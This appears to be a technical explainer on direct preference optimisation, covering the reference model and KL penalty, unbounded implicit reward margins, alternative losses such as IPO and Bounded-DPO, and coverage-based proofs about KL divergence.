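# KL regularisation in direct preference optimisation: is a reference-model penalty needed, and can the reference be trusted?

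## What does the reference model do in DPO?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, where a judge preferred one response to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to predict human judgements and then trains the language model to score well on those predictions.

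DPO uses two language models, the policy $\pi$, which is being trained, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is frozen. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses and before preference training. Each model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and DPO scores a response by how far the policy's probability has moved from the reference model's. This score is derived from an objective that penalises the policy for drifting away from the reference model, but the DPO loss does not measure that drift. Most of the disagreement about DPO stems from this difference, including whether preference training needs a reference model at all.

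### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). For instance, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and published 64,832 such comparisons. Even the researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

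A method that learns from such data needs some account of how likely a judge is to pick one response over another. DPO takes the usual one from RLHF, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

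Real judgements violate the model's assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Annotators also want different things, so no single reward function fits them all. DPO inherits both problems from RLHF.

### Why RLHF had a KL penalty

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs by choosing the $r$ under which the recorded preferences are most probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on

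$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence lowers the objective.

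Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it holds the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their story-continuation tasks it was also part of the task, since labellers judged the style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. When they trained a policy without the penalty, on a reward for positive sentiment, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty intact. The penalty kept the model's English natural, but by morning the model was writing sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

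Direct evidence supports the worry about the reward model's validity. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model, using different values of β, and asked people to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty.

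Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the penalty would be needed even with a flawless reward model. Without it, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Better exploration does not prevent this, because the collapse follows from the objective. They grant that one best answer may be all anyone wants in a task such as translation, but a model that has kept a full distribution can also show how uncertain it is.

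### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and remove the reinforcement learning by algebra. Take one prompt, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses at all. The best such distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

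Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The results are then divided by their sum over all responses, the partition function $Z(x)$, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For a single prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

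The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the optimum is unique. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula as a benchmark in 2019, four years before DPO. They estimated the reward that an ideal policy would earn by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. This took too much computation when the ideal policy diverged far from the original model. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response, and their 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 give more than $10^{112}$ of them.

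DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Four probabilities remain, all of which the two language models can compute directly. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters θ so that the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss, which is shortest with a symbol for the score of a response, $\hat r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$:

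$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The score $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside σ is the reward margin. Training increases this margin, and the formula sets no upper limit on it. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, any reward function has an equivalent in the form of $\hat r_\theta$, differing from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

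### What one training step does

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the two models give a pair of responses these log-probabilities, each summed over the tokens of the response:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −42 | −50 |
| Reference log-probability | −45 | −47 |
| Difference | +3 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.6, so the implied probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.6), about 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, about 0.44. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69.

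The policy separates the two responses by 8 nats, but the reference model already separated them by 2, so DPO counts only the other 6. This subtraction can hide a bad ranking. If the reference model had given the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42, and training had moved the policy to −47 and −45, the margin would again be 0.6. The policy would still give the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one.

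The gradient of the loss shows where the reference model enters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A step against this gradient raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering. In the example, the weight is σ(−0.6), about 0.35, down from 0.5 at the start of training. It would be 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, and below 0.01 for a pair with a margin of +5, which would contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. (The last line of the DPO paper's appendix derivation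 swaps the two rewards, but the main text has them right.)

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no gradient. It affects a DPO update only through the weight on each pair, which determines how much that pair still counts but not the direction in which it pushes the policy.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions need different samples. The penalised objective uses reverse KL:

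$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average runs over the policy's responses, so an estimate needs text from the policy as it currently stands. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe: generate responses with the model in training, score their tokens under both models, sum the log-probabilities and subtract. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead:

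$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Since the reference model never changes, one batch of its responses, generated in advance, can serve for a whole training run.

Reverse KL is large when the policy gives high probability to responses that are rare under the reference model, and forward KL is large when it gives very low probability to responses that are common there. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that gives the second one 0.9996 has a reverse KL of about 2.3 nats and a forward KL of about 6.7 nats.

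### Which way β works

A larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference model. In the two-response case, if the common response has a reward of 0 and the rare one a reward of 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the rare response from 0.10 to only 0.11 when β is 10, to 0.23 when β is 1, and to 0.9996 when β is 0.1. An infinite β leaves the reference model unchanged, and Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, label the original model as β = ∞ in their results. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates that, as the coefficient approaches zero, the optimal policy is determined increasingly by reward and can diverge from the starting distribution without bound.

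In the DPO loss, the margin is β times the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A margin of 0.6 requires a change of 6 nats when β is 0.1 and 60 nats when β is 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Published descriptions sometimes get the effect of the KL constraint backwards. Liu and colleagues report a "positive correlation" between the strength of the constraint and how often the policy gives the better response the higher probability. But in their measurements for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, weakening the constraint by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 raised that share from 49.5% to 70.4%. In the introduction to their survey, Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output, to overly strong KL penalties, but in a later theorem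 they derive it from having no penalty.

β also does not determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. Adjusting β this way requires a measurement of the KL, which the DPO loss does not provide.

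### Where the equivalence holds

The derivation shows that DPO and the penalised objective share an optimum. A trained policy reaches that optimum only if judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution, and the comparisons determine the reward of every response. In practice, the policy is a neural network partway through training on a finite set of pairs. Raheja and Pochhi therefore state that the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but not during optimisation.

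Early evidence was nevertheless encouraging. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small model by later standards, to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL. It beat even PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, when PPO had access to the true reward. The conditions were favourable, though, because the preference pairs came from the reference model, which wrote four completions for each of 25,000 prompts, and the classifier that ranked them was also the true reward. In their dialogue experiment, the responses in the 170,000 conversations came from an unknown language model, so they had to build a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

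In either case, the DPO loss averages only over the pairs in the dataset. If both policy log-probabilities in the worked example fall by 10, to −52 and −60, the margin is still 0.6 and the loss is still 0.44. The preferred response is now less likely than it was under the reference model, and the probability lost by the two responses has moved to other text. The KL term in the penalised objective would include that text, because it averages over whatever the policy writes, but the DPO loss is the same wherever the probability went.

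## Why can DPO's implicit reward grow without limit?

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. It keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a pair that a judge labelled once. The same holds if a hundred judges label the pair and all agree, because averaging a hundred identical losses gives the same loss.

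### With a known preference probability

The loss does have a finite minimum if judges disagree and the data record how often. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. The minimum is therefore where $\sigma(m) = p$, which means a margin of $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Beyond that point, the labels of the minority push the margin down harder than those of the majority push it up.

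The margin is β times the gap between the two log-ratios,

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

so the best gap is $\text{logit}(p)/\beta$. When $p$ is 0.9 the logit is about 2.2, which gives a gap of 22 nats at a β of 0.1 and 220 nats at a β of 0.01. In this case β does its intended job, since a pull ten times weaker allows a gap ten times wider. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same fact in a proof: if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a finite optimal reward exists.

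A finite gap can still be very large. A gap of 22 nats means that the odds between the two responses are about 3.5 billion times what they were under the reference model. At a β of 0.1, the best gap grows as judges agree more, reaching 46 nats for a $p$ of 0.99 and 69 nats for a $p$ of 0.999. At a $p$ of 1, it is infinite however large β is.

Preference datasets seldom contain enough labels to estimate the true preference probability $p$. With one label per pair, the chosen response always has an observed frequency of 1, whatever the value of $p$. If 80% of judges would prefer response A, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and the loss is then lowest at an infinite margin, as if the preference were certain. A single judge will choose response B 20% of the time, and the infinite margin then wrongly favours B.

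### Why the KL penalty stops working

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analysed how this affects the KL penalty in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They consider a family of objectives that apply an increasing function Ψ to the probability that judges prefer the policy's response to an alternative, and subtract a KL penalty whose coefficient, τ, has the same role as β. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to choosing the logit as Ψ.

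The logit grows faster as a preference probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67, and at a probability of 1 the reward is infinite. The KL penalty can stay finite even when the policy always produces the same response. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, a policy that always produces the first has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Even with a coefficient τ of 1,000, the penalty is only 693, which is too small to offset an infinite reward. When the first response is always preferred, the optimal policy therefore gives the second a probability of zero at every value of τ.

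Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this by training small policies with one parameter for each of three responses, a, b and c. The dataset had three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds and a range of values of τ, and the DPO policy always ended up putting all its probability on a. They also point out that the probability of a response that never wins a comparison goes to zero. They expect this to be more common in real data, where the number of possible responses is enormous and most appear at most once.

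In principle RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model fitted to unanimous labels has no finite optimum either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because researchers regularise the reward model and stop training it before the rewards grow too large. The KL penalty in the second stage can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO loses that protection because it skips the reward model. This is one reason some later methods train the policy to match the scores of a separate reward model.

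### One free parameter for each response

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extended the argument from one pair to a whole dataset in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response.

Their Proposition 1 is that, under these assumptions, every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β above zero. The proof idea is simple. The normalising constant of the policy cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so each pair's loss depends only on that pair's own two parameters. Training can widen every margin without a trade-off between pairs, and the total loss approaches its lower limit of zero only if all the margins go to infinity. (Strictly speaking, no finite setting of the parameters attains this minimum, so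 "minimiser" here means a limit.)

Corollary 1 describes these policies, under the added assumption that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimiser if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps a probability above zero, however small. A policy that gives a preferred response 0.8 and one that gives it 0.000001 can both approach zero loss, provided that the rejected response's probability shrinks fast enough. The rest of the probability may go to text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

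Fisch and colleagues say of β that "it can limit the speed at which the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution", but not change where training ends. A short calculation shows how. If the gap between two responses can move freely and training uses plain gradient descent with small steps, the time needed to reach a margin $m$ is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{m} + m - 1}{\beta^2}.$$

This time is finite for every margin and every β, so training eventually reaches any margin. But the time grows exponentially with the margin. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching a margin of 5. A larger β also greatly slows growth of the gap in nats. A gap of 100 nats takes about 80 times as long to reach at a β of 0.1 as at a β of 0.01. Adam, the optimiser Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, rescales small gradients and so reaches a given margin faster than this formula implies.

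### How far this carries over to language models

Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look. Most preference pairs are labelled only once or a few times, and a policy with billions of parameters has far more parameters than there are pairs. They expect DPO to degenerate on typical preference datasets unless something besides β regularises it.

However, a language model shares its parameters across all responses, so an update for one pair also changes the margins of others. Training is also short. In their summarisation experiments, Fisch and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes through a dataset of 30,000 pairs. They also used held-out data to select the final model. In a separate test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, their DPO policy beat the SFT model in 64.2%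 of comparisons and lost in 34.8%, so it could not have been near the degenerate optimum.

Later measurements also suggest that margin growth depends on what the labels contain. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tracked the implicit reward margin during DPO training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with preference labels from three sources. The margin grew most when the labels came from the model's own confidence (measured by inverse entropy), and more steadily when they came from a 30-billion-parameter judge. It stayed near zero when the labels came from a 1.7-billion-parameter base model judging its own answers, whose rankings bore little relation to the larger judge's. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, this difference should not exist, because separate parameters can fit arbitrary labels as easily as sensible ones. A plausible explanation is that a real model,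 in a short training run, widens margins mainly by learning patterns common to many pairs.

Where such patterns exist, the margins can become large. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured a margin of about 7 in a model trained with 4-bit weights, and about 3 when the measurement used the unquantised base model in 16-bit precision. A margin of 7 is usually read as a preference probability of 0.999 and a margin of 3 as 0.95, so the numerical format alone considerably changes how overconfident the policy appears. Nearly all the growth came from the rejected responses, whose implicit reward fell while that of the preferred responses stayed roughly level. However, the loss differed from plain DPO in that it divided log-probabilities by response length and included an SFT term that held up the probability of the preferred responses.

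The theory establishes that nothing in the DPO loss will stop the margin from growing, so the stopping point depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. Neither result shows the margin growing to infinity, since no finite training run could.

Early stopping is therefore the simplest remedy, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as standard practice. Fisch and colleagues demonstrate a drawback with a bag-of-words model, in which the probability of a response depends only on how many times each word occurs. Although this model shares parameters between responses, DPO can still reduce the probability of the preferred response, and does so faster when the preferred and rejected responses have similar wording. Stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs may therefore leave the dissimilar pairs undertrained.

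### Losses with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to change the loss itself. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability directly as the reward, without the logit. A reward that can only lie between 0 and 1 cannot overwhelm the KL penalty. The resulting loss for one pair is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The target comes from counting each pair twice. In the recorded order, the label is 1 and the target for the gap is $1/\tau$. In the reversed order, both are 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when the gap is halfway between these two targets, at $1/(2\tau)$.

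With a τ of 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats. In the previous section's worked example, the policy had already reached a gap of 6 nats. DPO with a β of 0.1 would keep widening it, with a weight of 0.35 on the pair, but IPO would narrow it by 1 nat. If two responses have equal reference probabilities and the judges are unanimous, the optimal IPO policy gives the winner a probability of 0.51 when τ is 10, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.993 when τ is 0.1. So τ controls how far the policy moves, as the coefficient was meant to do in the penalised objective.

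Other losses stop the growth in different ways. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and IPO with a version of SLiC whose loss is $\max(0, 1 - \tau h)$. This loss is zero once the gap $h$ reaches $1/\tau$, so training stops widening the gap there, but it doesn't shrink a gap that is already larger.

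Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss and changes the labels. It treats each label as wrong with some small probability ε, so the loss for a pair with margin $m$ becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this loss to Mitchell (2023), who called it conservative DPO, and derives it as an upper bound on the exact loss for randomly flipped labels. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls an equivalent formula "robust DPO". For a pair with one label, the conservative DPO loss has the same minimum as the loss for a known preference probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With ε and β both set to 0.1, the loss is therefore lowest at a gap of 22 nats.

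The table gives the gap, in nats, that minimises each loss, assuming the dataset has enough labels to reflect the true share of judges. DPO uses β = 0.1 and IPO uses τ = 0.1.

| Share of judges who prefer the first response | DPO | DPO with 10% label smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 22.0 | 5.0 |

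Between 90% and 99% agreement among the judges, the DPO gap more than doubles, while the smoothed gap grows by about two fifths and the IPO gap by less than a quarter. This growth is more useful to compare than the absolute sizes, which aren't fairly comparable because β and τ multiply rewards on different scales.

A finite target can also lead to a worse policy. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an example in which conservative DPO fits the preference data accurately but produces a policy whose most likely responses have low reward. In the same example, plain DPO puts probability on high-reward responses. Smoothing helps the policy match how often judges prefer one response to another, but it doesn't help the policy produce the response they like best.

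Fisch and colleagues found that IPO can narrow the gap between two responses when it gets more evidence that one is better. Suppose the data contain only two comparisons, b over a and c over b, and the reference model is indifferent between all three responses. IPO can then meet the target gap for both pairs exactly, which puts c two targets above a. Adding the comparison of c over a gives further evidence that c is better than a, but this pair has the same target as the others, so the best compromise narrows the gap between c and a from 2 targets to about 1.33.

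The result also depends on which responses the dataset compares. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for certain kinds of preferences, IPO separates the best responses more widely when more of the compared responses come from the top of the ranking. The gaps remain finite, but the policy becomes more concentrated even though τ and the judges' preferences are the same.

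Newer methods adjust the target. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* sets a separate target for each pair, based on that pair's rewards. *ξ-DPO* (2026) rescales the reward into a bounded ratio, so the target lies between −1 and 1 and researchers can choose it from the distribution of gaps before training. ξ-DPO builds on a method without a reference model, so its target limits the difference between two responses rather than how far they move from a reference.

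### What a bounded margin leaves free

Calandriello and colleagues say that IPO's squared loss keeps the policy regularised towards the reference model. Jiang, Huang and Wei dispute this in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024). The IPO loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so a policy can meet the target exactly while both responses become far more or far less likely than under the reference model.

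The IPO paper supports the objection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum, but only if the compared responses cover everything the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three responses, where the data compare only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives to the third. For a language model, the data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the proof's coverage condition is normally not met.

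Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tried to control one of the two probabilities as well as the ratio. Their loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. However small $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ becomes, the mixture cannot fall below $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin inside the loss. Any further improvement has to come from raising the preferred response.

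For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the Bounded-DPO loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. If λ is 0.5, its log-probability can fall at most 0.69 nats below its reference value. Plain DPO has no such lower bound. They report that Bounded-DPO outperformed the existing losses they tested.

Despite its name, Bounded-DPO doesn't give the ordinary DPO margin a finite target. Cho and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises its loss gives the preferred response a probability of 1 and the rejected response a probability of 0, so the rejected response's implicit reward is minus infinity, as it is under DPO.

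## Does a growing implicit reward push the model far from its reference?

A growing reward margin keeps lowering the DPO loss, but it doesn't necessarily move the policy far from the reference model. The margin compares two responses, whereas the KL divergence depends on every response the policy might generate. The margin can therefore be infinite while the reverse KL is small, and a policy with zero margin can still have a large reverse KL.

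### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of about 0.6, the rejected response about 0.4, and a third response, absent from the data, 0.000001. Training could widen the margin by removing the rejected response and rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to one. It could also move nearly all the probability to the third response, while shrinking the rejected response's probability by a much larger factor than the preferred one's. The table compares these two outcomes at a margin of 10, with a β of 0.1.

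| | Reference model | Policy that drops the rejected response | Policy that moves to the third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.6 | 0.999998 | 0.001 |
| Rejected response | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Third response | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.999 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 13.8 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 39 | 46 |

The two policies have the same loss, but one almost always writes the preferred response and the other almost always writes the third response, which no judge has compared with anything. Widening the margin further hardly changes either reverse KL. Dropping the rejected response gives a reverse KL of −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, even at an infinite margin. Moving to the third response gives at most −log 0.000001, or 13.8 nats, which is the largest reverse KL that any policy can have in this example. *Gradient-Gated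 DPO* (2026) likewise notes that two policies can improve the same preference objective during training while redistributing probability very differently.

Forward KL, by contrast, goes to infinity in both cases, because the reference model still writes the rejected response 40% of the time while the policy's probability of writing it approaches zero. An infinite margin therefore implies an infinite forward KL here, but DPO is derived from an objective that penalises reverse KL.

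For real text, dropping a rejected response produces an even smaller reverse KL. It equals $-\log(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$, and a full-length response usually has a very low probability under any model. In the first section's worked example, the rejected response had a reference log-probability of −47, so removing it would add about 4 × 10⁻²¹ nats. A sufficiently flexible policy could satisfy thousands of such pairs with infinite margins while its reverse KL from the reference model stayed close to zero. The infinite optimal margins that Fisch and colleagues proved are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a large reverse KL.

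Conversely, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0.999 has a margin of zero and a reverse KL of 13.8 nats. Anyone monitoring only the margin during training would miss this shift away from the reference.

### Coverage and the infinite-KL proofs

The third response causes trouble because the data contain no information about it. Reinforcement learning theory calls this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the reference model or the dataset gives probability to the responses that a trained policy may produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to compare DPO with RLHF. Their strictest condition, global coverage, requires a finite number $C$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

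$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

In the example above, $C$ is a million. If the reference model gives some possible response a probability of exactly zero, no finite $C$ exists.

Their Proposition 4.1 states that without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the true rewards almost perfectly on the reference model's responses and still have an infinite reverse KL. The proof again uses three responses, but now the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. The optimal policy also gives it zero, because multiplying zero by any reward factor leaves zero. Now lower the implicit rewards of the first two responses by the same small amount δ. Each of their probabilities shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, which leaves

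$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}.$$

If δ is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. The mean squared error of the implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's responses, is only 0.0001. Both rewards fell by the same amount, so the margin and the DPO loss are the same as at the optimum. But the policy now sometimes produces a response that the reference model never produces, so the reverse KL is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

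Proposition 4.2 gives the same result for IPO, even for a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly. As in the IPO paper's counterexample, the loss doesn't fix the third response's probability. If 90% of judges prefer the first response to the second and τ is 0.1, probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and 0 minimise the loss, and so do 0.055, 0.001 and 0.944. IPO's finite margin target therefore doesn't make the KL finite.

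The reverse KL cannot be infinite for a language model, because the softmax layer gives every token, and hence every string, a probability above zero. It can still be large if the reference model gives a response a very low probability. Suppose that the true rewards are all equal and the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.000001 instead of zero. A policy that gives this response 9.5% then has a reverse KL of about 1 nat. If the third response is a long string with a reference log-probability of −500, the KL is about 47 nats. The propositions prove only that such policies exist among those that fit the data, and training might never reach them.

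A reference model that gives every string some probability still doesn't give DPO a useful guarantee. Song and colleagues prove that with global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward and $C$ is at least the inverse of the smallest probability the reference gives any response. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, there are more than 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations. Their probabilities add up to one, so at least one must be below 10⁻¹¹². $C$ is therefore above 10¹¹², and the bound is uninformative for any realistic reward error.

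For RLHF, the corresponding bound uses a much smaller number. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$, so its reverse KL is at most $2R/\beta$. This is 20 nats when $R$ is 1 and β is 0.1. The shortfall then depends only on the largest probability ratio among policies within that distance of the reference model. This difference between RLHF and DPO depends on the limit on $R$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores would permit the same counterexample for RLHF. They consider this unrealistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing in DPO clips the implicit reward of a response outside the data.

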